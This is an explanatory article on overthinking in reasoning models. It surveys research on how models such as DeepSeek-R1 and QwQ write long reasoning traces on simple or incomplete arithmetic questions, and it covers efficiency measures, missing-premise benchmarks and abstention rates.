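# Overthinking in reasoning models: why they deliberate over unclear wording instead of computing simple answers

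## Reasoning models and the ways a question can be unclear

Reasoning models are language models that write a long chain of intermediate steps before they give a final answer. Developers train them to do this because it helps with hard problems. On easy or unclear questions, it can lead to overthinking, which is reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer. For example, in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, "What is the value of a?" without giving it any other information about a. R1 wrote thousands of tokens over several minutes and answered 2.

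A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. Researchers and providers measure length and cost in tokens. The text that R1 wrote before the "2" is its reasoning trace. DeepSeek's training rewards the model for putting the trace between markers, so anyone can separate it from the answer and measure it.

The first widely known reasoning model was o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) shows that o1's accuracy on the AIME, an exam for the strongest American high school mathematics students, rises with more training and with more time spent reasoning before the answer. On the 2024 exam, o1 solved 74% of the problems, while GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model that writes no reasoning trace, solved 12%. OpenAI chose to show users only a summary of o1's traces. DeepSeek released its models to the public,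 which is probably one reason so much of the research on overthinking uses R1 and related models.

DeepSeek also described how it got there. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) the company started from a model that could only predict text, told it to reason first and answer afterwards, and rewarded it for correct final answers in the right format. No part of the reward depended on length. The resulting experimental model, R1-Zero, still came to write traces of hundreds and then thousands of tokens, while its AIME score went from 15.6% to 77.9%. Partway through an equation with nested square roots, one intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait" and went back to its first step. (R1 itself went through several further training stages, partly to make its traces readable.)

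A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it cannot do a long calculation in one go. Writing more text helps because the model can write down an intermediate result and read it back, or detect a mistake and try another method. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu et al., 2026) surveys evidence from inside the networks that fits this account. Reasoning models use about as many layers as the text predictors they came from, which suggests that the gain comes from longer text rather than deeper computation on each token.

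### Two ways to waste tokens

A model can recompute an answer it has already found, or it can deliberate over what the question means. Both make the trace longer, so a token count alone does not distinguish them.

Researchers have measured recomputation more thoroughly. *DyCon* (2026) marks the first step in each trace where the correct answer appears. In three representative models, that step typically came in the first third to first half of the trace. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) studies six open models, using 16 traces for each question and probing repeatedly for the answer along the way. Its "overthinking ratio", a measure of surplus reasoning, averaged between 41.1% and 74.4% depending on the model. The ratio was higher on competition problems from MATH (78.8%) than on graduate-level science questions from GPQA (61.4%).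 These figures call for some caution because the model, unlike the researcher, does not know which answer is correct. Some of the reasoning after the first correct answer is useful checking.

Recomputation can occur even when a question is clearly worded. *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) includes a trace for the question of what 1 raised to the power 2^235,423,523 equals. The answer is 1, as for any power of 1. The trace starts with an explanation of what a power is, the calculation 2³ = 8, and a comment on the size of the exponent. These steps are unnecessary, but they are all about the mathematics. The trace comes from a method designed to reduce overthinking, so it is a mild case.

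Fan and colleagues asked s1.1-32B, another reasoning model, for the value of ((γ)) + Ξ without giving either Greek letter a value. The model considered whether γ was the Euler–Mascheroni constant (about 0.5772) and whether the double parentheses were tensor notation. It counted the five letters in the word "gamma" and added 14, because Ξ is the fourteenth letter of the Greek alphabet, to get 19. It also considered programming languages, surface tension and shear strain. After more than 70 paragraphs, it settled on Greek numerals, in which γ is 3 and Ξ is 60, and answered 63. The only calculation behind that answer is 3 + 60, and nearly all the rest of the trace is deliberation over wording.

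Fan and colleagues measure the two kinds of waste separately. They measure ordinary overthinking by comparing the lengths of different models' responses to the same well-formed question, and the effect of a missing fact by counting the extra tokens a model writes once that fact is removed. The distinction also affects which remedies work, because ending a trace as soon as it reaches the correct answer would help with the power of 1 but not with the question about γ and Ξ, which has no correct answer.

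### Six kinds of unclear input

"Unclear" covers several different problems, and they call for different responses. Simple arithmetic shows the differences best, since the calculation itself takes no effort.

| Kind of input | Example | What a sensible person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malformed but obvious | "Waht is 7 pluss 5" | Computes: 12 |
| Ambiguous | "What is half of 6 plus 4?" | States an assumption: 7, or 5 if "half" applies to the whole sum |
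| Missing a premise | "Ann buys 5 more apples. How many does Ann have now?" | Asks how many Ann had before |
| Contradictory | "Ben has 7 pencils. Of these 9 pencils Ben gives away 5. How many are left?" | Points out the conflict, then asks, or gives both answers: 2 or 4 |
| Padded with irrelevant detail | "On Tuesday Mia, aged 9, buys 7 pens and 5 pencils. How many things is that?" | Ignores the day and the age: 12 |
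| Bare fragment | "7 + 5 =" | Computes: 12 |

The malformed question and the padded question each have exactly one answer. Researchers often guarantee this for padded questions when they build the test. The procedure in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems* (2025) starts by asking a language model to add one redundant condition to a problem while keeping the original solution unchanged. A reader has to notice that the added condition is irrelevant and can then ignore it.

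Conventions settle the meaning of many questions that would otherwise be ambiguous. For example, 1 + 2 × 3 is 7, not 9, because multiplication comes first. Ordinary English has no equally strong convention for "half of 6 plus 4", which could be 7 or 5. Giving both answers takes only a few words, so it is easier than asking which was meant. If the two readings led to different work that took two days, asking would be better.

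Fan and colleagues formally define missing-premise questions. Let P be the facts in a question, Q what it asks for, and F(P, Q) the set of answers to Q that follow logically from P. Let P′ be the facts that remain after one is removed. The result is a missing-premise question if |F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1, meaning that there was exactly one valid answer before the removal and there no longer is. Removing a fact can never make more answers provable, so |F(P′, Q)| must in practice be zero. Many answers remain compatible with the question, but none follows from it.

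In one of their examples, Kyle paid $19.50 for last year's best-selling book, and the question asks for the original price without giving the discount. GPT-4o explained that it needed the discount and offered to do the calculation with it. R1 also wrote, in the second paragraph of its trace, that the discount was missing. It then considered whether sales tax was involved, whether this was a trick question, and whether an earlier part of the exercise had been lost. It ended by guessing a discount of 25%, from which it correctly calculated an original price of $26.

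Asking for a missing fact makes sense only if somebody can supply it. In 1841 Gustave Flaubert sent his sister a problem about a ship with a cargo of cotton, twelve passengers, a broken mainmast and a north-east wind, and asked for the captain's age. That question combines padding with a missing premise, and the sensible reply is to decline to answer.

Contradictory questions have too many facts rather than too few. *FlowEdit* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines them as questions whose conditions cannot all hold at once, although smaller sets of those conditions can. Each largest consistent set that gives a unique answer counts as one resolution. In the example of Ben's pencils, dropping the 9 leaves 7 − 5 = 2, and dropping the 7 leaves 9 − 5 = 4. Tang and colleagues argue that a model should present every resolution with its answer, rather than simply reject the question, which is the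 usual view. This seems right for Ben's pencils, because the asker can easily see which number was a mistake. But the problems in the paper have at most four resolutions, and with many more than that, a short clarifying question would serve the asker better.

Researchers do not fully agree on what a good response to an unclear question looks like, and the disagreement affects the scores. Holding back an answer is usually called abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines it broadly enough to include caveats and partial answers. In its example, a dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. The most useful reply, "Five milligrams for every kilogram; what does she weigh?", would count as abstention under this definition. Fan and colleagues are stricter in part of their work.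 Their grading instructions for a set of bare formulas treat a formula with variables as an answer, so a model that responds to "What is the value of ln(a + b)?" by repeating ln(a + b) has not abstained.

Kirichenko and colleagues also sort questions differently, by the reason a model should decline to answer. Their "underspecified context" is close to a missing premise, and "underspecified intent" is close to ambiguity. A "false premise" resembles a contradiction, but the question conflicts with the facts rather than with another part of itself. Their other groups are questions with no known answer, questions about recent events and questions of personal opinion, none of which arises in simple arithmetic.

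Time spent on the wording is not always wasted. The gap in "What is the value of a?" is visible at once, but in advanced mathematics a flaw in the question can be as hard to find as a solution. For *Soohak*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 99 problems that mathematicians and students had submitted for a benchmark and that reviewers had rejected as ill-posed, because of contradictions, missing assumptions or the lack of a unique answer. A model scored only if it diagnosed the flaw. Of the eleven models tested, which newer ones have since replaced, GLM-5 did best at 49%, while GPT-5 scored 43%, Gemini 3 Pro 41% and Claude Opus 4.5 27%. Someone who receives such a problem should think about it for a long time before calling it broken. In the arithmetic cases a first look is enough, so deliberating further is overthinking.

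### Why a fragment is a special case

"7 + 5 =" is hardly unclear to a person, but the right response for a language model depends on what it was trained to do with text.

Training starts with a base model, which only predicts the next token. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the user supplies a sequence of tokens and the model continues it until it produces an end token or reaches its length limit. After "7 + 5 =", the most likely continuation is 12, but the model is continuing the text rather than answering a question.

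Instruction tuning changes the model's task from continuing a text to responding to it. Developers collect k pairs of an instruction and a suitable response, and adjust the model to make the responses more probable. In the notation of *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), they minimise the average of −log p(response | instruction) over the k pairs. A chat template then wraps each message in markers that show whether the user or the assistant is speaking. When the marker for the end of the user's turn follows "7 + 5 =", the model has to write the assistant's turn instead of continuing the user's line, so it has to treat the fragment as a request.

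For "7 + 5 =", continuing the text and answering the request give the same result, 12. For other fragments, the results differ. AlShikh, Daaboul and colleagues (2023), in *Becoming self-instruct*, use the example "What if". A base model may continue with "people had 40 legs?", whereas an instruction-tuned model should say that the question looks incomplete and ask for the rest. The researchers cut real instructions short and used a classifier to judge whether each output read like a reply or a continuation. Among the base models, LLaMA-7B produced replies to 19% of the fragments and OpenAI's davinci to 17%, compared with 83% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 80% for GPT-4.

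These models are old, and the measure is rough. GPT-2, also a base model, scored 67%, and the classifier did not check whether replies were any good. A further test by AlShikh and colleagues gives better evidence because it changed only the text around the fragment. When they put LLaMA-7B's fragments in a standard template that presents them as instructions, the model's share of replies rose from 19% to 71%.

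A reasoning model writes a trace before it replies. The template DeepSeek used for R1-Zero has the assistant reason before answering, whatever the user has written. The traces described above, on the power of 1, the Greek letters and Kyle's book, all open by restating what the question asks for. If a trace on "7 + 5 =" opens the same way, the model writes about the request before it writes 12.

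## How long models reason about simple problems that are clearly worded

Reasoning models write at length about simple questions even when the wording is clear. To measure how much length unclear wording adds, one has to subtract this baseline. It was already large in the first reasoning models, and most of it repeated earlier computation.

### Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3

In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, to add 2 and 3. QwQ reached 5 after 39 tokens and went on to write 901, in which it solved the problem 13 times. It split the addition into smaller steps, counted objects, checked the result by subtraction, set up an equation, and converted the numbers to binary and to Roman numerals. It considered what the question meant only in the last two solutions, which examined whether modular arithmetic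 or a programming context would change the result. On average, reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens as conventional models to reach the same answer to this question.

To see how typical this was, Chen and colleagues gave QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 three sets of mathematics problems: ASDIV (elementary school), GSM8K (harder grade-school word problems) and MATH500 (high school competitions). They defined a "solution" as any part of a response that contains an explicit answer. In more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct. In a summary of the version they published in 2025, they put the figure more cautiously, at more than 85%.

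They also proposed two measures of efficiency. Outcome efficiency is the share of a response's tokens that the model needed to reach its first correct answer, averaged over the N questions in a test:

ξ_O = (1/N) Σ σᵢ · T̂ᵢ / Tᵢ

Here Tᵢ is the number of tokens in response i, T̂ᵢ is the number up to the first correct answer, and σᵢ is 1 if the response contains a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The value for 2 + 3 is 39/901, or 4.3%. Suppose a test consisted of this question, a second on which the model reached the correct answer halfway through its response, and a third on which it never did. Outcome efficiency would then be (4.3% + 50% + 0%)/3, or about 18%.

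Process efficiency is the share of tokens in solutions that use a new strategy, whether or not those solutions are correct. GPT-4o sorted QwQ's 13 solutions into seven strategies. The first solutions in each group have 39, 109, 39, 29, 29, 19 and 59 tokens, so process efficiency is 323/901, or 35.8%.

On ASDIV, QwQ's outcome efficiency was 41.9% and R1's was 45.9%. On MATH500, which is much harder, both were more efficient, at 52.3% and 51.0%. Within MATH500, QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions per problem on the two easiest levels and 3.0 on the two hardest. Its responses to the hardest problems were still longer overall because each solution was longer.

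An outcome efficiency of 100% would be a bad target because it would rule out any checking. When Chen and colleagues built examples of good responses for training, they kept the first correct solution and one more round of verification. By their count, the second solution has only a 50% chance of introducing a new strategy and otherwise repeats the first one, which weakens the case for extra solutions as a way of looking at a problem from several sides.

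### What simple questions cost

School mathematics is a narrow subject, and Chen and colleagues did not screen their problems for ambiguity. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a broader test, *OptimalThinkingBench*, and designed it to exclude ambiguous questions. They had a language model, Llama-4-Maverick, write questions with reference answers in 72 subjects and four formats: a number, a multiple choice, a short phrase or an open-ended reply. Llama then answered each question eight times, and the researchers kept only the questions for which all eight answers matched the reference, on the reasoning that people or models who read a question differently will answer it differently. This left 1,327 questions, to which they added 133 easy problems from the MATH collection.

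The filter can miss ambiguous questions because the same model wrote, answered and graded them all. If Llama always answered 7 to "half of 6 plus 4", that question would pass. But the filter removes questions that Llama interprets in more than one way, and those that remain are mostly very plain. One, for example, is how long a 1-metre steel rod is in centimetres.

Every reasoning model spent an average of at least 100 tokens on simple, clearly worded questions, and most spent more than 1,300. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used 154 and o3 used 235, while Qwen3-8B, a later Alibaba model, used 1,588 and Magistral Small, from the French company Mistral, used 3,303. The lowest average was about a twentieth of the highest, so reasoning models did not have to produce long traces on easy questions. These models are all from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

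Aggarwal and colleagues combine accuracy and length in one score. A correct answer after k tokens of reasoning gets 1 − k/1,000 points, or none if k is 1,000 or more. This is equivalent to their definition of the score as the area under a curve of accuracy at each token limit. Qwen3-8B scores 95.8 without a reasoning trace and 16.3 with one.

The models were slightly more accurate when they produced a reasoning trace, although the researchers write that models overthink simple questions without improving performance. The Qwen3 models averaged 94.5% without a trace and 97.0% with one, and Claude Sonnet 4 went from 97.4% to 99.3%. For Qwen3, that is one more correct answer in every 40 questions. At about 1,500 tokens a question, each extra correct answer takes roughly 60,000 tokens. Whether this is a waste depends on how serious a mistake would be.

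The length of a model's reasoning depends partly on features of the question that have little to do with its difficulty. Models wrote substantially more when the answer was a number than when it was a multiple-choice option or an open-ended reply, even if the number was a simple fact to recall. The extra text did not improve accuracy on these questions in four of the five models tested. Models also used about 42 more tokens for each completely irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that models treat numbers as a sign of difficulty because they were trained on so much mathematics.

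In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested 53 models on 14 tasks, such as adding, dividing, sorting and finding a median, with freshly generated numbers between −1,000 and 1,000. Phi-4-reasoning, a version of Phi-4 that Microsoft trained to write long reasoning traces, wrote 16 times as much as Phi-4 and scored almost seven points lower. On one division problem, Phi-4 used 47 tokens, while Phi-4-reasoning used 1,456 and checked its result three times, with no benefit. On a multiplication problem, Phi-4-reasoning wrote 3,214 tokens and made an arithmetic error.

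Srivastava and colleagues rely heavily on this pair, but other pairs in their results show the opposite. The smaller Phi-4-mini gained more than 15 points when Microsoft trained it to reason. This is unsurprising because some of the "basic" tasks involve adding or sorting up to 64 numbers, and writing down intermediate results helps with that.

*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues, 2025) offers a cleaner comparison. It tests the same model with its reasoning trace on and off, using word problems sorted by school grade, and measures length in words.

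| Source | Model | Questions | Accuracy without → with reasoning | Length without → with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Phi-4 → Phi-4-reasoning | 14 arithmetic tasks | 78.9% → 72.2% | 379 → 6,066 tokens |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Phi-4-mini → Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 14 arithmetic tasks | 54.6% → 70.2% | 292 → 3,172 tokens |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Grade 1 problems | 97.4% → 100% | 47 → 320 words |
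| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Grade 5 problems | 76.0% → 90.4% | 127 → 702 words |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-235B-A22B | GSM8K | 74.8% → 91.5% | 118 → 1,022 words |

With a reasoning trace, Qwen3 wrote seven times as much text on first-grade problems to fix the last 2.6% of its answers. On fifth-grade problems the trace raised accuracy by 14 points, so not all of the extra text was overthinking. But even on GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the extra text brought no measurable gain.

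Letting stronger models reason for longer did not change their accuracy on the basic arithmetic. GPT-5 and o3 have effort settings that let the user control how much they reason. Srivastava and colleagues found that o3 scored 97% at low, medium and high effort, but used about 8% more tokens at the higher settings. GPT-5 scored 97% at both medium and high effort.

### What the extra text consists of

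One example from Zhang and colleagues is a problem about seven red apples and two green apples in a basket. The model calculated that 7 plus 2 equals 9, and then wrote "Wait, that seems straightforward. Is there any trick here?" It double-checked, found another way to think about the problem, and got 9 again. After the trace, it explained the addition once more in its answer to the user. Nearly all of this is recomputation. The exception is the question about a trick, which concerns what the asker might have meant, even though the problem was entirely clear.

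Zhang and colleagues built an analyser called TRACE to study such traces in bulk. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first cuts each trace into "sub-thoughts", self-contained passages that each contain an answer. It then labels whether each sub-thought verifies an earlier answer, corrects it, returns to an earlier path, tries a new approach or goes off topic. TRACE uses these labels to draw a graph in which each distinct answer is a point and each move between answers is an arrow. A verification that confirms the current answer becomes a loop. Finally, TRACE overlays the graphs for similar questions and drops the rare points and arrows to leave the common pattern.

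Four large open models showed two patterns. Qwen3-235B-A22B was an "Explorer" that moved between several possible answers and often abandoned a correct one it found early. The other three, including Qwen3-32B, showed "Late Landing". Their early answers were mostly wrong, but they gradually approached the correct one and then verified it repeatedly.

These patterns appear only in traces with at least three different answers, so they describe reasoning about questions such as the date 2,316 days after November 18, 1185, much better than reasoning about 7 + 2. When a trace contains one or two answers, its graph is usually a straight line, and overthinking on a simple sum is probably just a loop at the end of that line.

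Zhang and colleagues define overthinking as reasoning that continues after the marginal return has dropped below a threshold ε. The marginal return is the change in accuracy per additional unit of thought, typically one sub-thought. With ε = 0, overthinking begins once another sub-thought no longer raises accuracy. On a set of date questions, Qwen3-235B-A22B reached that point after its eighth sub-thought. Its accuracy was 63.3% at that point and 52.9% at the end of its complete traces. The definition is based on accuracy averaged over many questions, so it can't be used to judge whether a single step in one trace, such as "let me double-check", was useful.

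Srivastava and colleagues labelled about 5,000 responses by hand. They found four kinds of waste, which were repeated verification, self-contradiction, irrelevant exploration and, in fewer than 2% of traces, a failure to stop at all. About 11% of traces used the extra tokens well, by splitting a task into steps that someone could check. The labels have no category for deliberation over wording. Some of it may have been labelled as irrelevant exploration, but there is probably little of it on tasks like "sort these numbers".

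### Length and difficulty

The length of a model's reasoning trace is closely related to the problem's difficulty, but traces for easy problems are still longer than they need to be.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, start from the idea that an efficient model would write in proportion to the number of steps a problem requires. In their opening example, DeepSeek-R1 does not do this. They gave it a summation problem, a squaring problem, and a combined problem that required doing the sum and then squaring the result. R1 used about 300 more tokens on the squaring problem than on the combined one, and its accuracy was 12.5 points lower.

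This striking example comes from only one problem and a handful of samples. In their main experiments the researchers drew eight responses per question, and if they did the same here, 12.5 points amounts to one wrong answer. Lengths also vary a lot by chance. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers* found that the amount of surplus reasoning differs substantially between traces from the same model on the same question.

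In one of the larger, more informative experiments, Zhang, Sun and colleagues wrote 40 problem templates and made 30 versions of each, in which the model has to perform an operation once, twice and so on up to 30 times. The rank correlation between the number of steps and the length of the reasoning, which would be 1 if length always rose with the number of steps, was above 0.96 for nine of the ten models and 0.875 for the smallest.

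For the other, they joined 250 pairs of unrelated competition problems and compared the tokens a model used on each pair with the total it used on the two problems separately. The two figures differed by 32% to 53%, depending on the model. A pair can take more or fewer tokens than its two problems do separately. In one case, the smallest model used 2,177 and 3,547 tokens on two problems and always solved them, but it used only 732 on the pair and got both right a quarter of the time.

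The useful amount of reasoning also depends heavily on a problem's difficulty. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that the best budget for the easiest problems in MATH500 was about 1,000 tokens, compared with 7,500 for the hardest.

### When more reasoning turns a right answer wrong

The extra text discussed so far mostly just uses more compute. It can also make answers worse, although the evidence for this comes largely from harder problems.

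In *When More Thinking Hurts*, a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 was right in 54.2% of traces with 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and in 47.3% of those with 12,000 to 16,000. This doesn't establish that longer reasoning lowers accuracy, because harder problems lead to longer traces, which could explain the whole decline. Forcing the model to reason to a given length produced a similar drop, from 53.8% to 48.2%. This is somewhat better evidence, since the model did not choose the length.

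Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, cut each reasoning trace at every line break, added a sentence announcing that the model had suddenly found the answer, and made the model answer immediately. This shows the first point at which the model could have answered correctly. They call everything after that point "verbose" overthinking, which only wastes tokens, if the final answer is also correct, and "harmful" overthinking if it is wrong.

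Most of their models work with images, but they also tested two on text alone. Qwen3 had a correct answer at some point but ended with a wrong one in 22.1% of cases on the science questions in GPQA and 33.3% on the 2025 AIME. Always stopping at the first correct point would have raised its AIME accuracy from 58.3% to 91.7%.

No real system could achieve that 91.7%, because finding the stopping point requires knowing the answer. A trace with more than a hundred stopping points also gives the model more than a hundred chances to guess the right option in a multiple-choice test. Caldarella and colleagues reply that harmful overthinking in their image-based tests was more common on free-form questions than on multiple-choice ones (24% against 11%), and that guessing would produce the opposite pattern. The AIME result also supports them, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and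 a lucky guess is unlikely. I still expect luck to inflate the GPQA figure.

When models spoil a correct answer on image-based tests, they more often misread the picture or draw a conclusion that does not follow than miscalculate. Caldarella and colleagues had a language model classify 4,842 harmful traces from these tests, and calculation errors were not the largest group for any model on any benchmark. In one trace about a food web, the model correctly answered that krill would decrease if the gulls disappeared, but later changed its answer to herring, even though it explained that herring would increase.

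This kind of harm is less likely on simple questions, because the models almost always reach the right answer and keep it. The small accuracy gains in OptimalThinkingBench suggest that reasoning corrects more answers than it spoils on these questions. But Aggarwal and colleagues found individual cases in which a model identified the correct answer and then abandoned it.

Models sometimes reach a correct solution and then doubt the wording of the problem. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compares models with compressed copies of themselves, which store each weight in fewer bits to save memory. On a problem about eight-digit numbers, the original model gave a short solution. A copy compressed to 3 bits also reached the correct reasoning early, but then wrote "Wait, but maybe 'eight-digit' means something else?" It also considered whether the digits had to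 be 0s and 1s, and whether the phrasing was a trick.

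## What a missing fact does to the length of reasoning

In April 2025, Fan and colleagues measured how much an unclear question adds to this baseline by deleting a fact from clear questions and giving both versions to the same model. On grade-school problems, DeepSeek-R1's responses were more than two and a half times as long without the deleted fact, although nearly all of them contained an early remark that something might be missing.

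### Four sets of incomplete questions

Fan and colleagues built four sets of missing-premise questions, and the gap is much easier to see in some than in others.

MiP-Formula ("MiP" stands for "missing premise") is a set of 50 formulas that a program assembled from numbers, Latin and Greek letters, and operations such as addition, sine and square root. Each contains at least one letter that has no given value and isn't a well-known constant. The question about γ and Ξ comes from this set. It has no answer even if γ is read as a well-known constant, because Ξ still has no value.

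For MiP-SVAMP, Fan and colleagues shuffled elementary-school word problems so that a story about one thing ends with a question about another. They picked 300 by hand to make sure none was solvable by accident. Strictly speaking, these questions have the wrong story rather than a missing fact, and the mismatch is obvious.

MiP-GSM8K is the largest set, with 582 questions. Fan and colleagues took GSM8K problems with two or three numerical conditions and deleted one condition at random from each. People then removed any problem that was still solvable. To notice the missing number, a reader has to think briefly about what the calculation needs.

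For MiP-MATH, the researchers read all 500 competition problems in MATH500, chose 58 that were suitable for removing a premise, and removed one from each by hand. Noticing that a premise is missing from these problems can require real mathematical reasoning. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reused this set, reports 52 problems.

Only the GSM8K and MATH sets pair each incomplete question with its complete original, so they give the cleanest measure of the missing fact's effect. The MATH set is about a tenth the size of the GSM8K set, so most of this evidence comes from grade-school problems.

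Fan and colleagues tested seven reasoning models, including R1, QwQ-32B, s1.1-32B and OpenAI's o1, and five models that write no reasoning trace, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. They recorded the length of each response (trace and answer together), whether the model abstained and, where a reference answer existed, whether it answered correctly. They used GPT-4o to judge abstention and correctness from the last two paragraphs of each response.

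The abstention figures are somewhat harsh because they judge only the ending of a reply. R1's reply about Kyle's book included a note to the user that it was assuming a 25% discount, but the note came before the calculation, and the last lines give only the answer, $26. Fan and colleagues would count this as an answer, while AbstentionBench, which accepts caveats, might count it as abstention.

The sampling method may also have affected the lengths. Fan and colleagues had the open models choose the most likely token at every step, which tends to make long outputs repeat themselves. They did this for both complete and incomplete questions, but it probably causes more repetition when a model is already revisiting the same ideas.

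### Longer responses and fewer abstentions

R1 averaged 1,226 tokens on the complete grade-school problems. When a fact was missing, it averaged 3,246 tokens and abstained 16.5% of the time. GPT-4o's average length barely changed, from 212 tokens to 202, and it abstained on 46.9% of the incomplete problems. On those problems, R1 wrote 16 times as much as GPT-4o and abstained about a third as often. GPT-4o also did poorly, answering more than half of the questions that had no answer.

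The preprint lists the same baseline length for two of the models, which may be a copying error, but a separate count supports the figures for R1. Fan and colleagues split each response into steps at the blank lines, and R1's average rose from 21.2 steps to 54.2, nearly the same proportion as the rise in tokens. GPT-4o's average fell from 6.2 to 4.7.

All the models wrote more and abstained less on the MATH questions than on the grade-school ones. Some of this is understandable, because a model that hasn't noticed the missing information has no reason to stop. But the gap is easy to see in the formulas, and the reasoning models wrote long responses to those too. Gemini 1.5 needed only a few short paragraphs for the formula with γ and Ξ. It suggested what each symbol might stand for, explained that the double parentheses are not standard notation and that Ξ usually names a function rather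 than a number, and concluded that the expression was undefined. s1.1 considered some of the same possibilities but answered 63.

### What fills the extra text

Fan and colleagues counted words that tend to mark a change of direction or a guess. The table gives average counts per response on the grade-school problems, first for complete questions and then for incomplete ones.

| Model | "alternatively" | "wait" | "check" | "perhaps", "maybe", "might" | Steps |
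| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7 → 16.9 | 3.5 → 14.4 | 2.5 → 3.8 | 4.3 → 44.7 | 21.2 → 54.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.1 → 11.5 | 0.4 → 19.7 | 0.2 → 1.0 | 0.4 → 38.4 | 12.7 → 54.9 |
| s1.1-32B | 4.0 → 42.0 | 6.0 → 21.9 | 3.0 → 5.5 | 7.8 → 84.8 | 29.0 → 79.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 6.7 → 47.0 | 6.4 → 19.4 | 3.4 → 5.0 | 12.4 → 94.1 | 39.2 → 97.9 |

(R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is a smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, a method called distillation.)

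When a fact was missing, R1's responses were about 2.6 times as long, but "alternatively" and the guessing words rose about tenfold. "Check" rose only by half, so it became rarer relative to the length of the text. This fits the distinction between recomputation and deliberation over wording. On 2 + 3, most of the extra text consisted of solving the sum again. When a fact is missing, there is no result to verify, and the extra text consists mostly of possibilities. The counts don't show what each possibility was about. A "maybe" can introduce a new reading of the question or an invented fact, such as a discount.

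After the first doubts in its trace about Kyle's book, R1 reread the question and confirmed that it mentions no discount or sale. It then called the original price P and worked out that a 20% discount would make P equal to 19.50/0.80. But the question gives no percentage, so R1 dropped the calculation and went back to interpreting the question.

Fan and colleagues identified five such moves in one response by s1.1. The model rereads the question, recalls relevant knowledge, proposes an assumption, doubts its own reasoning, and pauses to check. This single illustration does not establish how often each move occurs, but it suggests why the process lasts so long. On a complete question, these moves usually lead to an answer, and the model can stop. If the user left out a necessary fact, none of the moves can produce it, so each assumption is as open to doubt as the one before.

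Fan and colleagues also tried to measure repetition directly. They turned each step of s1.1's responses into a vector representing its meaning and compared every step with every other. The average similarity was 0.45 for complete questions and 0.50 for incomplete ones, and the variance was about a tenth as large for incomplete questions. They conclude that responses to incomplete questions are considerably more redundant.

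This evidence is weaker than the word counts. A rise of 0.05 is small, and the comparison covers only responses with more than 50 steps. s1.1 averages 29 steps on complete questions, so the complete questions included in the comparison are unusual. There are probably also fewer of them, and an average over fewer responses is noisier, which could explain part of the difference in variance.

### Early doubts that rarely lead to abstention

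The long responses might mean that reasoning models don't notice the missing fact. To test this, Fan and colleagues gave GPT-4o the traces one paragraph at a time and asked whether each paragraph expressed a suspicion that the answer might depend on an unspecified condition. GPT-4o's judgements were not very stable, so the researchers ran the test three times and combined the results.

On the grade-school problems, R1 expressed such a doubt in 95.5% of responses, on average at step 2. QwQ did so in 99.6% of responses and s1.1 in all of them, both before step 2 on average. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B did so least often, in 83.3% of responses, and latest, at step 3.9 on average. On the formulas, all four models expressed doubt every time, usually in the first paragraph.

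R1 therefore flagged the problem at about step 2 of 54 and kept reasoning. Its responses expressed doubt about the question in 95.5% of cases and abstained in 16.5%, so at least 79% expressed doubt and still gave an answer. This is the study's most important result, because it means that better detection alone would not solve the problem. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since presented a training method that targets this gap.

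But expressing doubt is not quite the same as recognising a fault. Fan and colleagues give the rates only for incomplete questions, and reasoning models also express doubt about complete ones. In the example about seven red and two green apples, the model's output included a question about whether there was a trick. If R1 produced something similar on half of all complete questions, its 95.5% rate would be much less impressive. The word counts suggest that it does so less often, but they are a poor substitute for the missing comparison.

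In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five small reasoning models flawed versions of competition problems, told them not to add assumptions, and allowed them to reply "I don't know." When the models failed, they either invented what they needed and answered, or kept reformulating the problem until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens.

Liu and colleagues then interrupted the failed traces at many points and made the model answer immediately. In more than half of the traces that had run to the limit, the model correctly abstained at at least one of these points. Some of those abstentions may have been luck, so they also asked the model at each point to explain why the question was unanswerable, and it often gave the right reason. But this request reveals that the question is unanswerable, so a correct explanation does not show that the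 model had already worked that out.

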